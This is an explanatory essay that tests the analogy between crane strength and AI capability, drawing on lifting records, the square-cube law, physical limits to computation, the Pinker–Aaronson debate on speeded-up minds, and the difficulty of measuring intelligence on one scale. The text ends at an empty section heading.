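# Can machine capability be scaled up without limit, as crane strength seems to be, and who must prove it?

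## What does the crane comparison claim, and how do cranes scale?

The crane comparison is an argument about how far artificial intelligence (AI) could exceed human ability. People once lifted everything with their own muscles, but the largest cranes now lift more than ten thousand times as much as the strongest person. Some people expect thinking machines to follow the same path, with engineers building bigger and bigger ones without ever having to stop. Critics answer that intelligence is not a quantity like lifting power, or that the gains from building bigger run out. The two sides also disagree about evidence, since nobody has built a machine of unlimited ability or proved that one is impossible.

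The comparison matters in practice because AI developers have made much of their progress by building larger models. A model is a program with many adjustable numbers, and developers train it on a large body of data to improve its predictions. Larger models trained on more data have tended to predict better.

Capability is what a system can do, measured by its performance on stated tasks, such as the load a crane can raise to a given height or the share of a set of mathematics problems that a program solves. Scaling means raising capability by adding resources, which are steel, engine power and ballast for a crane, and data, model size, running time and compute for an AI system. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run the system, and engineers usually count it in arithmetic operations. A ceiling is a level of performance, on one task or in general, that a system cannot exceed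 however many resources are added. Headroom is the distance between human performance and the ceiling. Someone can have good reason to think the headroom is large without knowing where the ceiling is, or whether there is one.

### The argument, step by step

Written out, the comparison runs like this:

1. Human muscle has limits. No training programme will let a person lift ten tonnes.
2. Machines passed those limits by other means. A crane contains no muscle.
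3. Thinking is physical work too. The brain is an organ that burns energy and passes signals between cells.
4. So machines can pass the limits of human thinking, again by other means.
5. People can always build a larger machine, so machines can pass human thinking by any margin.

Steps 1 to 4 correct the mistake of treating one mechanism's limit as the limit of the task. A steel cable can lift a load at a tension that would tear muscle fibre. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who is sceptical of most talk about superhuman AI, accepts this point. In an exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, which Aaronson (2022) published as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Pinker wrote that an artificial system can match or exceed a natural one while working in a different way, as aeroplanes do.

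Step 3 is harder to justify than it looks, because lifting has a natural unit and thinking has no equivalent. Raising one tonne by one metre takes about 9,800 joules of energy, whoever or whatever does the lifting, so "twice as much lifting" has an exact meaning. Thinking also takes energy, and a computer's operations are easy to count, but neither measures how good the resulting answer is. In *Analogies for thinking about intelligence as a quantity* (2023), the AI researcher Julian Togelius writes that mass has a simple quantitative definition of a kind nobody has found for intelligence. He complains that debates about AI often assume a single quantity "that you can have arbitrarily much of". The lack of a unit doesn't necessarily defeat the comparison, since strength in the everyday sense is itself only a bundle of correlated abilities, as the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued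 in Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023). But "any margin" in step 5 still needs a measure to mean anything.

Step 5 has a second problem, which is unrelated to intelligence. The first four steps don't cover margins, and step 5 adds a new premise that a larger machine is always possible and always does more. For cranes, this is an ordinary engineering claim that anyone can check.

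### Skyscrapers, steam drills and forklifts

The crane version seems to have no identifiable first author. Its published relatives use other machines, and most of them stop before step 5.

AISafety.info, a website that publishes introductions to AI risk, notes that skyscrapers are much larger than people and bulldozers much stronger, and also cites aeroplanes and bridges. It then expects machines to become much more capable than people at solving problems in general. It calls such a system a superintelligence, meaning one that far exceeds the best humans across most cognitive tasks. The article concedes that this system "wouldn't be infinitely intelligent" and could not solve every problem. It predicts only that the system would hugely outperform people in important fields such as science, engineering and military strategy.

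In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks (2023), director of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research organisation, compares AI to a steam-powered drill rather than a crane. He retells the legend of John Henry, the American railway worker who raced the drill into a mountainside, won, and died of the strain. Hendrycks writes that people still beat machines at many tasks, as Henry beat the drill, but that no one with a hammer could compete with a modern drilling machine. He expects machines to eventually outdo people at thinking too, "often vastly so". Even a vast gap would be finite, so this bold forecast does not imply that machine capability can grow without limit.

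The online essay *Plenty of Room Above Us* comes closer to the picture of an ever bigger crane. It notes that the skull and the body's energy supply limit the brain, whereas engineers could build AIs "on the scale of buildings or cities or larger". Alexander explicitly makes the link to size, suggesting that superintelligent machines are philosophically no stranger than very big ones.

An earlier satire, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), published on 1 April 2017, offers seven mock proofs that no machine could be larger than a human. One is that "human-level largeness" is meaningless, because largeness might be height, volume or weight. Another is that nobody understands how a human embryo grows, so nobody can build anything that outgrows a human. Each proof copies a familiar argument against superhuman AI, and the satire seriously weakens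 the argument that machines cannot exceed a human trait because the trait is complicated or hard to define. Togelius replies that the jokes are clever but work only if intelligence and mass are the same sort of thing.

The satire pretends to refute a prediction that machines could exceed human size "by a significant margin", and its only claim of limitlessness comes from the people it mocks. Their third proof says humans can be as large as they like, because they can stand on a chair, climb on one another's shoulders or put on a thick sweater, and no physical law sets an upper bound. This is funny because the absence of a known law is such poor evidence that a person could be any size. Anyone who defends step 5 on the ground that no one has found a limit makes the same inference.

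The computer scientist Boaz Barak uses a lifting machine to make a different point. In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”*, on the blog Windows on Theory, he compares himself with the strongwoman Olga Liashchuk, who can carry a 300-kilogram yoke for 24 metres in under 20 seconds. He is far weaker than she is, but he and a forklift together are stronger. Barak concludes that strength, if it means what one can do with it, belongs to a whole system rather than to an individual, and that people can pool it or divide it between jobs. He applies this to GPTs (generative pretrained transformers, the kind of language model behind ChatGPT). Developers spend most of the computing effort on training such a model to continue text. In his view, this produces a problem-solver with no goals of its own, which a person or another AI can drive like a forklift. If most of the intelligence is in a machine that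 many parties can use, he expects a world of many competing actors to be more likely than one with a single dominant AI.

One of the seven mock proofs parodies a similar-sounding argument by claiming that larger-than-human machines are impossible because no machine could ever be larger than that machine and a human together. The parody doesn't apply to Barak, because he uses the pairing to ask who controls the machines' extra capability, not to deny that machines surpass people. The pairing does show that the phrase "exceed humans" is ambiguous, since the human might be bare-handed or might also have a machine. The crane comparison and every lifting record below use the bare-handed human as the baseline.

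Barak also comes closest, in this group of writings, to claiming that capability has no limit. He argues that almost any problem posed in digital form can be turned into a problem of continuing a sequence, so as successive GPTs improve at that task they are "arguably becoming arbitrarily intelligent". He hedges this claim, and his argument about who holds the power does not depend on it. But the inference is incomplete, because a system can improve at every step without ever passing a fixed level.

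### Exceeding, exceeding widely, and having no limit

A little notation shows where the gap lies. Let H be the best human performance on some task, on a scale where multiples make sense, and let P(r) be the performance that a machine reaches with resources r. The comparison runs three claims together:

- **Machines can exceed humans:** for some r, P(r) > H.
- **Machines can exceed humans by a wide margin:** for some r, P(r) > kH, where k is a large number such as 1,000.
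- **Machine capability has no limit:** for every number k, however large, there is some r for which P(r) > kH.

A single machine can prove either of the first two claims, but no finite number of machines can prove the third. A crane that lifts 10,000 times as much as a person proves the wide-margin claim for k = 10,000, but not for k = 10 million.

A system can keep improving as it gets more resources and still have a ceiling. Suppose it scores 100 − 100/r on some test, where r is the units of resources it uses. It scores 50 with 2 units, 90 with 10 and 99 with 100, but it never reaches 100. If the best human scores 60, the system can beat that score by less than 40 points, so it can never double it. However, a proof that a ceiling exists does not show how close humans are to it.

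Pinker and Aaronson disagree widely, though neither defends the claim that machine capability can be scaled up without limit. Pinker grants that machines can outdo people at particular tasks and expects "just better and better gadgets", but he denies that brilliance is a general power that engineers can scale up. Aaronson replies by imagining a machine that thinks as Einstein did, but a thousand times faster. If such a machine is possible, then so is something that most people would call superintelligent. A thousandfold speedup is large but finite, so his argument doesn't depend on unlimited scaling.

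The claims also require different evidence. The burden of proof is the obligation to supply evidence, together with a rule for what to believe or do until someone supplies it. One working machine or one sound design is enough to defend the wide-margin claim, but a defender of the no-limit claim has to rule out every possible ceiling. A critic who asserts a ceiling at a particular height has to supply evidence for that height.

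### What people and cranes can lift

In a deadlift, the lifter raises a loaded bar from the floor and stands upright with it. The Mexican strongman Raúl Flores set the record for the conventional stance, 511 kilograms, at the 2026 World Deadlift Championships in Birmingham, England. According to Men's Fitness Online, he beat the previous record by one kilogram, under rules that allow a supportive suit and wrist straps. Eddie Hall lifted 500 kilograms in 2016, so the record rose by about 2 per cent in ten years.

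Attempts to lift more have mostly failed. Two of the world's best lifters tried 515 kilograms in Las Vegas in May 2026, and neither succeeded, according to Fitness Volt's *Hafthor Bjornsson & Mitchell Hooper Fall Short of 515-kg (1,135.4-lb) World Record* (2026). Generation Iron (2026) reported that the South African Colton Engelbrecht lifted 520 kilograms, but he used the wide "sumo" stance, and his straps made the lift unofficial. The choice of figure hardly matters for a comparison with cranes.

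The largest mobile cranes on land are ring cranes, whose boom and counterweight turn on a big circular track. The SK6000, from the Dutch heavy-lift company Mammoet, is rated for up to 6,000 tonnes and can lift 3,000 tonnes to a height of 220 metres, according to The Construction Index's *Mammoet begins testing 6,000-tonne crane* (2024). Its maximum load is about 11,700 times Flores's record. The Chinese manufacturer XCMG (2026) announced in August 2026 that it had finished the first half of a ring crane for 14,000 tonnes, or 27,400 times the human record. The crane would reach that rating only with a second unit lifting alongside the first.

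Cranes that do not have to travel by road can lift even more. The crane vessel *Sleipnir*, which the Dutch contractor Heerema put into service in 2019, carries two cranes that can each lift 10,000 tonnes. Together they could lift about 39,000 times what Flores did. In 2008, a fixed gantry crane called Taisun, at a shipyard in Yantai, China, lifted a barge of just over 20,000 tonnes. The SK6000, usually billed as the "strongest land-based crane", is therefore the strongest only among land-based cranes that can move from site to site.

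The claim that machines can exceed humans by a wide margin therefore holds for lifting. If anything, the ratio understates the gap, because a deadlift raises the weight only to hip height, while the SK6000 can lift its load to the height of a skyscraper.

The crane does much worse when its lift is measured against its own weight. The SK6000 needs 4,200 tonnes of ballast for its heaviest loads. Even if its weight included only this ballast and none of the steel, it would lift only about 1.4 times its own weight. A person who lifted 511 kilograms at that ratio would weigh nearly 360 kilograms, far more than any champion strongman. One of the strongest cranes in the world is therefore weaker than champion strongmen relative to its weight, for a reason that has been known for about four centuries.

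### The square-cube law

Galileo Galilei explained in *Two New Sciences* (1638) why larger structures are weaker relative to their weight. The strength of a column, a bone or a cable depends on its cross-section, the area exposed by sawing through it, while its weight depends on its volume. If every dimension of a solid beam doubles, its cross-section becomes four times as large and its volume eight times as large. If L is the size of an object whose shape and material stay the same, strength grows with L² and weight with L³. The weight that each square centimetre of cross-section has to carry therefore grows in proportion to L.

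Galileo applied this to animals. He wrote that a small dog could perhaps carry two or three dogs of its own size on its back, but he doubted that a horse could carry even one other horse. A giant with the proportions of an ordinary man would collapse under his own weight unless his bones were much thicker or made of a harder material.

A toy model shows the effect in a crane. Let a crane of size L have a total strength of 10L² and a weight of L³, both in the same arbitrary units. The crane has to hold itself up before it can hold anything else, so what remains for the load is

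net lift = 10L² − L³.

The coefficients 10 and 1 are invented. The model compares only how area and volume grow with size, and ignores height, wind and the risk of tipping over.

| Size L | Strength 10L² | Own weight L³ | Net lift | Net lift ÷ own weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 40 | 8 | 32 | 4 |
| 5 | 250 | 125 | 125 | 1 |
| 6.67 | 444 | 296 | 148 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 640 | 512 | 128 | 0.25 |
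| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

Net lift peaks where the slope of the curve, 20L − 3L², is zero. This happens at L = 20/3, or about 6.7, where the net lift is about 148. Beyond that size, a bigger crane lifts less, and at L = 10 it can support only its own weight.

The gains from adding material shrink long before net lift peaks. Going from size 1 to size 2 takes 7 more units of material and adds 23 units of lift. Going from size 5 to the peak also adds 23 units of lift, but takes 171 units of material. Economists call this diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit of a resource brings a smaller gain than the one before. A builder who watched only net lift would see it rise until size 6.7 and might well expect it to keep rising. Lift relative to weight, shown in the last column, gives better warning because it falls from the start. By that measure, Galileo's dog is also stronger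 than his horse, and the strongman is stronger than the crane.

The same law applies to the ground under a crane. The SK6000 exerts a pressure of up to 30 tonnes per square metre on its site. If Mammoet doubled every dimension of the crane and its ballast, they would weigh eight times as much and stand on four times the area, so the pressure from their weight would double.

### How engineers move the peak, and what it costs

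Engineers still built stronger cranes because they could change the shape and the material. In the model, net lift is aL² − bL³, where L is the crane's size, a is the strength of the material, and b is the weight of the structure relative to its size. Net lift peaks at L = 2a/(3b), where it equals 4a³/(27b²). Engineers can therefore raise the maximum by increasing a or reducing b.

A better material raises *a*, and the maximum lift grows with the cube of *a*. With steel of twice the strength and the same weight, the best crane is twice as large and lifts eight times as much, about 1,185 units instead of 148. But high-strength steel costs more and takes more care to weld. It is also hardly stiffer than ordinary steel, so a slender boom still bends and buckles at about the same load. And the strength of any material depends on the bonds between its atoms, so *a* cannot grow without limit.

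A better shape lowers b. Crane booms are usually lattices of thin tubes, because a lattice leaves out material that would add weight but carry little load. If a new shape halves the weight for a given size and keeps the strength, the greatest net lift rises fourfold. But a lattice has many joints, which a crew has to put together on site, and it can buckle long before the metal itself gives way.

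Counterweights keep a crane from tipping over when it holds a heavy load out to one side, a danger the toy model omits. How strongly a load tips the crane depends on its load moment, which is its weight multiplied by its horizontal distance from the crane. A crane can therefore lift its headline capacity only when the load is close enough. XCMG's machine has a maximum load moment of 700,000 tonne-metres, so it can lift its full 14,000 tonnes at 50 metres but at most 7,000 tonnes at 100 metres.

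Ballast increases the load moment a crane can handle, but it adds a lot of weight. SPE, the Society of Petroleum Engineers, described a lift of nearly 3,000 tonnes at a yard in Nigeria, where the contractor ALE was placing modules on a floating oil-production vessel. ALE loaded its crane with 4,000 tonnes of ballast, about a third more than the load weighed. All of the ballast had to be brought to the site, and the ground had to bear the ballast, the load and the crane together. A floating crane can pump water into its hull as ballast, but it can work only where there is enough water to float it.

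The remaining method is to use several cranes at once, and the toy model puts no limit on their total lift. Two cranes of the best size lift 296 units, and a hundred lift nearly 15,000. Small cranes also lift far more for their weight. Seventeen cranes of size 1 lift 153 units and weigh 17, while the single best crane lifts 148 and weighs 296. But the formula leaves out geometry and coordination. Seventeen small cranes may not reach high enough or fit round the load, and the load needs a safe attachment point for each. They also have to move together, because if one lags, its neighbours take up its share and may fail in turn.

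XCMG's two-unit crane gives some idea of the effort involved. According to Global Times' *China rolls out world’s highest-capacity circular rail crane in major engineering breakthrough* (2026), XCMG and its partner Sinopec began developing it in 2015, and the more than 100 slewing motors that turn it on its track must stay in step to within millimetres. By 2026, one of the two units had been built.

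### One design made larger, or a succession of designs

The record-holders did not come from enlarging a single drawing. Mammoet developed the SK6000 from two earlier series, the SK190 and the SK350, as Global Construction Review's *World’s biggest crane takes shape in the Netherlands* explains. Marriott, in *On site*, a visitor's account of the assembly, adds that the back mast reuses boom sections from the 5,000-tonne SK350, and that Mammoet put the giant together with the help of much smaller cranes, one of 250 tonnes and one of 140. (People still did the designing. Whether machines could take that over, and what would follow if they did, is a separate question.)

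The SK6000 is moderately stronger than its predecessor, the SK350. CCE Online News reports that testers took the SK6000 to a load moment of 520,000 tonne-metres, well over one and a half times the SK350's rating. But this compares an overload test of the new crane with the normal rating of the old one. If the testers were at 125 per cent of the rated load, the like-for-like gain is more than 20 per cent, which fits the increase in lifting capacity from 5,000 to 6,000 tonnes.

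In the toy model, each design has its own curve with its own peak. New materials and shapes start new curves, and the record for cranes follows the highest curve available at each date. The record can keep rising even though every curve eventually bends down. Similarly, the machines that would easily beat John Henry today are later inventions, not larger copies of the steam drill he raced.

Record crane strength has risen to tens of thousands of times human strength, but that does not prove it can rise without limit. At every date, the strongest crane had a definite maximum load. Step 5 of the argument, "people can always build a larger machine", could mean that one design can always be enlarged or that someone will always find a better design. The first claim is false for cranes. The second is a forecast about future inventions, and existing cranes cannot guarantee it.

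## Why expect machines to have room far above the human level?

People who expect machines to think far better than humans argue from the constraints on the human brain, the physics of computing, what a faster human mind could do, and the gaps in ability between species and between people. None of these arguments depends on the comparison with cranes or requires capability to be limitless. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, grants that physics and the principles of computation may cap the intelligence possible in our world, but he sees little reason to think that human thinking is close to the cap.

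### A brain built under constraints

In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Aaronson asked in July 2022 why anyone would expect the human brain to be near the limits of what is physically possible. The head has to pass through the birth canal, and the body has to carry the brain and feed it. Humans were also not selected for skill at algebraic number theory.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) lists several physical limits on the brain. It runs on about 20 watts, as much as a dim light bulb. Its neurons, the cells that carry its signals, fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip can run at two billion cycles a second, about ten million times as fast. Nerve signals travel at a few hundred metres a second at most, and light is about a million times faster. The brain also has to fit inside a skull, while a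 supercomputer can fill a warehouse. Carlsmith concludes that human mental abilities are "nowhere near any sort of hard limit".

These ratios compare components, and a faster component does not necessarily produce a better answer. The point about number theory also needs care, because headroom depends on the task as well as on the brain. A brain can be close to the best possible at a task even if natural selection did not optimise it for that task. Natural selection did not optimise us for noughts and crosses, yet most adults can learn to play it perfectly, so a machine cannot play it better. Machines have much more headroom in long multiplication, where a person needs minutes for a calculation that a cheap chip does in a fraction of a microsecond.

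A safer but weaker conclusion is that removing constraints can't make the best possible design worse. If engineers may use more power, more space and faster parts, they can still use every design that was possible before. This doesn't show how much the best design would improve, if at all.

Evolution seems to have come close to a limit in at least one respect. *The Physical Limits to Genius*, an article by the journalist Douglas Fox in Scientific American, describes research by the neuroscientist Simon Laughlin on axons, the fibres along which neurons send signals. Thinner axons would let the brain pack in more neurons. But the molecular gates that produce the signals sometimes open at random, and in a very thin axon one stray opening can set off a false signal. Laughlin and his colleagues calculated that axons become impossibly noisy at a diameter of about 150 to 200 nanometres. The brain's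 thinnest axons probably already misfire about six times a second, and slightly thinner ones would misfire more than 100 times a second. Thicker axons are less efficient, because doubling the width doubles the energy use but speeds up the signal by only about 40 per cent.

Fox also reports that bees, octopuses, crows and mammals have the same basic circuit layout for tasks such as vision and navigation, so evolution may have found a neural design that leaves little room for improvement. But these limits apply to brains made of neurons and don't limit thinking in general, just as the strength of muscle didn't limit how much machines could lift. Transistors also become unreliable as they shrink, but engineers can then look for a new technology, whereas an animal lineage has to modify what it already has.

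Engineers might get stuck too. Chalmers considers whether the human mind might be a local maximum, where every small change makes it worse even though much better designs exist. He doubts that this would stop progress for long, because minds can vary in an enormous number of ways and a designer can go straight to a very different design without building the poor ones in between.

Given the constraints on the brain, machines can very likely exceed humans at many tasks. A wide margin is plausible wherever speed, memory or size helps, but we can't calculate it from these constraints alone.

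### How much computation physics allows

Physics does provide figures, though for computation rather than intelligence. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer, who worked at IBM, argued that erasing information has a minimum energy cost. A bit is a single 0 or 1. To erase it, a computer resets it to 0 whatever it held before, so two possible states become one. By the second law of thermodynamics, that loss of variety inside the computer requires at least an equal gain outside it, in the form of heat. The minimum energy for each erased bit is

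E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, E is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A device that runs on the brain's 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

It is hard to say how close the brain comes to this bound, because nobody knows how to count its operations directly. Researchers instead estimate how many operations a computer would need to perform the same tasks, usually counting floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions, subtractions, multiplications or divisions. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for a 2020 report published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between neurons, and each passes on a signal about once a second. If a computer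 needs 1 to 100 operations to model each signal, the total is 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ a second, and lower firing rates bring the bottom of the range down to 10¹³. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ are needed at under 10 per cent.

Other methods give different answers. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina does the equivalent of a billion calculations a second. The figure for the whole brain is then a thousand to a million times higher, depending on whether one scales by neurons, mass or synapses. Newer neural-network models of the retina lead to much higher totals, but Carlsmith gives these little weight because the models may use far more computation than the task requires.

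| System or limit | Rate per second |
|---|---|
| Brain, scaled up from Moravec's retina estimate | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations |
| Brain, Carlsmith's main range | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP |
| Brain, scaled up from neural-network models of the retina | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP |
| V100 computer chip, using 300 watts | 10¹⁴ FLOP |
| Fugaku supercomputer | 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP |
| Landauer's bound for 20 watts | 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures |

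An ordinary computer erases bits with each FLOP. When it adds two 8-bit numbers, it ends up with one 8-bit number and loses at least 8 bits. At about 10 erasures per operation, 20 watts would be enough for 7 × 10²⁰ operations a second at Landauer's bound. That is 700,000 times Carlsmith's middle estimate for the brain, but only seven times the highest estimate in the table. The brain is probably far from Landauer's bound, but we don't yet know how far.

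The brain is still very energy-efficient. If it does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, it gets 5 × 10¹³ operations from each joule, about five times the figure that *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gave for the chips of early 2025. Similarly, the strongman was stronger than the crane relative to his weight. But a data centre that draws a gigawatt uses 50 million times as much power as the brain, just as a crane has far more steel than a strongman has muscle.

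Landauer's bound applies only to erasing information. The physicist Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle carry out any computation in reversible steps, which erase no information and so are not subject to the bound. Useful reversible hardware would have to be extraordinarily precise. Michael Frank, a researcher in the field, expects it to make today's best devices look crude.

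Quantum mechanics limits the speed of even reversible machines, because a system with a given amount of energy needs a minimum time to switch from one distinguishable state to another. Hans-Joachim Bremermann treated a computer's whole mass as energy and arrived at a limit of c²/h, where c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant, or about 1.36 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second per kilogram. Critics objected that he had misread the uncertainty principle. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd used a later theorem and got 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ logical operations a second for a one-kilogram "ultimate laptop", about four times Bremermann's figure. Its memory would look like a thermonuclear explosion, and Lloyd warns that engineers may never reach the limit. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* gives bounds a thousand times lower for a machine that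 works on many steps in parallel and a billion times lower for one that works in sequence. Even the lowest of these figures is more than 10²⁰ times Carlsmith's middle estimate for the brain, after allowing thousands of logical operations for each FLOP.

All these limits count against the last step of the crane comparison, that people can exceed human thinking by any margin because they can always build a larger machine. A larger machine can compute more, but any finite mass has a maximum rate, even if that rate is extremely high. At Bremermann's limit, a computer as heavy as the Earth would process about 10⁷⁵ bits a second.

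### Why more computation may not mean more intelligence

A cow's brain is more than 100 times the size of a mouse's, yet Fox reports that the cow is no smarter. Much of the extra tissue manages a bigger body, and wiring takes up a larger share of the brain as brains get bigger. Computers can also waste resources. Carlsmith repeatedly warns that 10¹⁵ operations a second would match the brain only with the right software, which may be very hard to create. Fugaku already had 400 times that speed in 2020, when nobody knew how to make it do everything a person can.

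Davidson and colleagues also tried to estimate the room for better software. They measure it in "effective compute", in which a program that gets the same result with a tenth of the calculation counts as ten times the hardware. They estimated that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, and assumed that training GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, would take 10²⁹. If each operation were equally useful, the model would be 100,000 times less efficient than a human learner.

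Davidson and colleagues then add 4 to 12 orders of magnitude for ways a machine could learn more efficiently than a person. People spend little of their lives on focused study, they could learn from better material, and a blind evolutionary search produced their brains. This brings the software total to 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 13. They allow about 6 more for improving chips to near Landauer's bound. Making more chips adds 5 if the energy comes from sunlight that reaches the Earth, or 14 if it comes from the Sun's whole output. Using the software midpoint, they estimate the remaining room at 24 to 33 orders of magnitude.

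The software figure is the least certain part of this sum. The added 4 to 12 orders of magnitude are a judgement, and the two ends of that range differ by a factor of 100 million. Physics supports a wide margin for more computation, but effective compute is only an input to capability. A 10²⁴-fold increase might bring an enormous gain in capability or a modest one, depending on how quickly the returns diminish. Davidson and colleagues call their work a rough research note, dismiss infinite progress as implausible, and expect each kind of improvement to level off eventually.

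### Einstein, a thousand times faster

Aaronson put a thought experiment to Pinker in which a computer simulates Einstein's brain neuron by neuron, a thousand times faster than the original, beginning with the physics he knew in 1904. This avoids the software problem because it starts with a mind that already worked. The year Einstein needed to reach special relativity would shrink to about nine hours, and the decade from there to general relativity to less than four days. In a year of running time, the simulated Einstein would have a thousand years in peak mental condition.

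Aaronson then adds the mathematicians John von Neumann and Srinivasa Ramanujan, the novelist Jane Austen and others, all equally fast and able to work with thousands of copies of themselves. He thinks they would soon become the main intellectual force on Earth. He uses the example because it assumes only that a computer can simulate a brain and run faster than one. He doesn't expect engineers to build AI this way.

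The speed looks achievable. If 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough to match a brain, running a thousand times faster would take 10¹⁸ operations a second, about two and a half times what the supercomputer Fugaku could do. A neuron-by-neuron simulation might need far more, and nobody has a map of Einstein's neural wiring. But these are practical obstacles, and no known law of nature rules out the machine.

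Pinker, who also denies that there is a single intelligence to speed up, argues that the extra speed would achieve much less than Aaronson supposes, because the number of possible scientific theories must grow exponentially with their complexity and a constant speed-up extends an exponential search only slightly. Suppose that each extra component doubles the number of candidate theories. Since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, a searcher who works a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more components in the same time. If a blind search could previously cover theories with 40 components, it could now cover those with 50, but a true theory with 200 would still be far out of reach. Pinker concludes that scientists make progress by knowing where to look, which takes quality of thought as well as speed.

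Aaronson answers that the simulated Einstein already knows where to look, because a copy of Einstein has all his shortcuts before anyone speeds it up. This works for the discoveries Einstein made. His search for general relativity took about a decade, however many theories were possible, and running a thousand times faster would cut that to under four days. The answer is weaker for discoveries he never made, such as the unified theory of physics he sought for much of his later life. A faster Einstein might only have failed sooner. Aaronson admits that a thousand years of work might not have produced much more than the real Einstein did, but he calls this a radical position that needs its own defence.

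In a comment on the debate, the computer scientist Ernest Davis imagined speeding up a mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejected special relativity, atomic theory and Darwinian evolution. This would probably produce thousands of mediocre papers, so Davis doubts that speed has much to do with genius. Chalmers also does not count extra speed alone as extra intelligence. But capability rises with speed whenever a task has a deadline.

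Pinker also objects that science has to wait for experiments. Space probes and clinical trials take as long as they take, however fast anyone thinks. The size of this effect depends on the project. If thinking takes up a share f of its time and experiments take up the rest, thinking a thousand times faster speeds up the whole project by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − f + f/1,000).

If thinking becomes 1,000 times faster but experiments do not, a project that spends half its time on thinking finishes only about twice as fast. The speedup is about 10-fold if thinking takes 90 per cent of the time and about 91-fold if it takes 99 per cent. Only a project with no experiments gets the full 1,000-fold speedup. A clinical trial would therefore gain little, while pure mathematics would gain a great deal.

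The formula assumes that fast thinkers need the same experiments as slow ones, which may be too pessimistic. Another commenter, Mateus Araújo, pointed out that the theoretical basis for special relativity existed by 1862, 43 years before Einstein published the theory. A fast enough thinker could have found it then without waiting for new data.

If the thought experiment's premises hold, a machine can exceed any individual human and can finish work that is mostly thinking far faster. The factor of 1,000 applies to speed, and the gain in discoveries could be much smaller.

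### Mice, chimpanzees and von Neumann

Carlsmith takes the great variation in natural minds, among people and across species, as evidence that much better minds are possible. Aaronson describes a superintelligence as something as far beyond von Neumann in understanding and insight as von Neumann was beyond an average person. Chalmers sets a higher bar, a superintelligence at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

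Large differences in ability seem to have required only modest differences in brains. Von Neumann's brain had the same basic design as everyone else's and ran on about the same power. Fox reports that humans have about 86 billion neurons, while gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees have 20 to 40 billion. If a two- to fourfold difference separates the species that builds particle accelerators from other great apes, another increase of that size might matter a great deal.

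But neurons may explain only part of the gap between humans and chimpanzees. Carlsmith notes that a single human without education or help might do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, so accumulated knowledge accounts for much of the gap. He also points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them, so a gap in intelligence does not always bring a matching gap in what animals can achieve.

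People have built cities for only a few thousand years, a short time in evolutionary terms, and no earlier species built any. If intelligence rose gradually until one species could just manage a civilisation, that species probably has close to the minimum intelligence needed. It would be an odd coincidence if this were also the maximum possible. Chalmers similarly says it would be surprising if evolution had recently hit an upper bound. A slowdown could be less of a coincidence, however, because evolution tends to stop enlarging an organ when the drawbacks outweigh the benefits. Laughlin doubts that brains face a hard limit but expects diminishing returns.

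All of this evidence comes from the human level or below, and differences within that range do not show how much room there is above it. Young children differ widely at noughts and crosses, yet the best of them already play perfectly. Someone who knew only their results could easily conclude from the wide spread that much better play was possible.

Performance above the human level is better evidence, and Carlsmith also cites machines that match or beat people at calculation, games and image recognition. A chip that does 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations a second proves that machines can far exceed people at arithmetic, as the SK6000 crane did for lifting. The differences between natural minds make it plausible that machines could also far exceed people at scientific research or strategy, but don't prove it.

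## Is intelligence one quantity that can be increased?

A crane has a load rating in tonnes, but AI systems have only scores on many different tests, called benchmarks. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay of August 2026, explains why these scores are a poor substitute. A pupil who gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test is probably better at maths than one who gets 4, but not 50 per cent better. The scores rank the two pupils but don't measure how much better one is than the other.

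Odds of winning seem to be an unreliable scale of skill at games, even though one player can have exactly twice another's odds against the same opponent. The best chess engines never lose to a human, so their odds against us have no finite value, but it would be odd to conclude that they are infinitely better at chess. They dominate largely because people make clear mistakes that the engines avoid.

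Whether capability has a limit can even depend on the scale used to measure it. The system described earlier scores 100 − 100/r on a test with r units of resources, and the best human scores 60. The system's score stays below 100, so it can never reach double the human's. Another scale is the odds of a right answer, meaning the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. The human's odds are 60 ÷ 40, or 1.5, and the system's are r − 1, which has no upper bound. With 1,501 units, the system has 1,000 times the human's odds and a score of 99.93. Both descriptions are correct, so anyone who asserts or denies a limit has to name the scale.

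Real measurements have the same problem. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of software task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The figure was 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for its successor, Opus 4.6. If minutes measured capability, that upgrade would have added more than all earlier AI research combined. But doubling this length corresponds to solving only about 6 percentage points more of METR's tasks.

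### Pinker on g and superpowers

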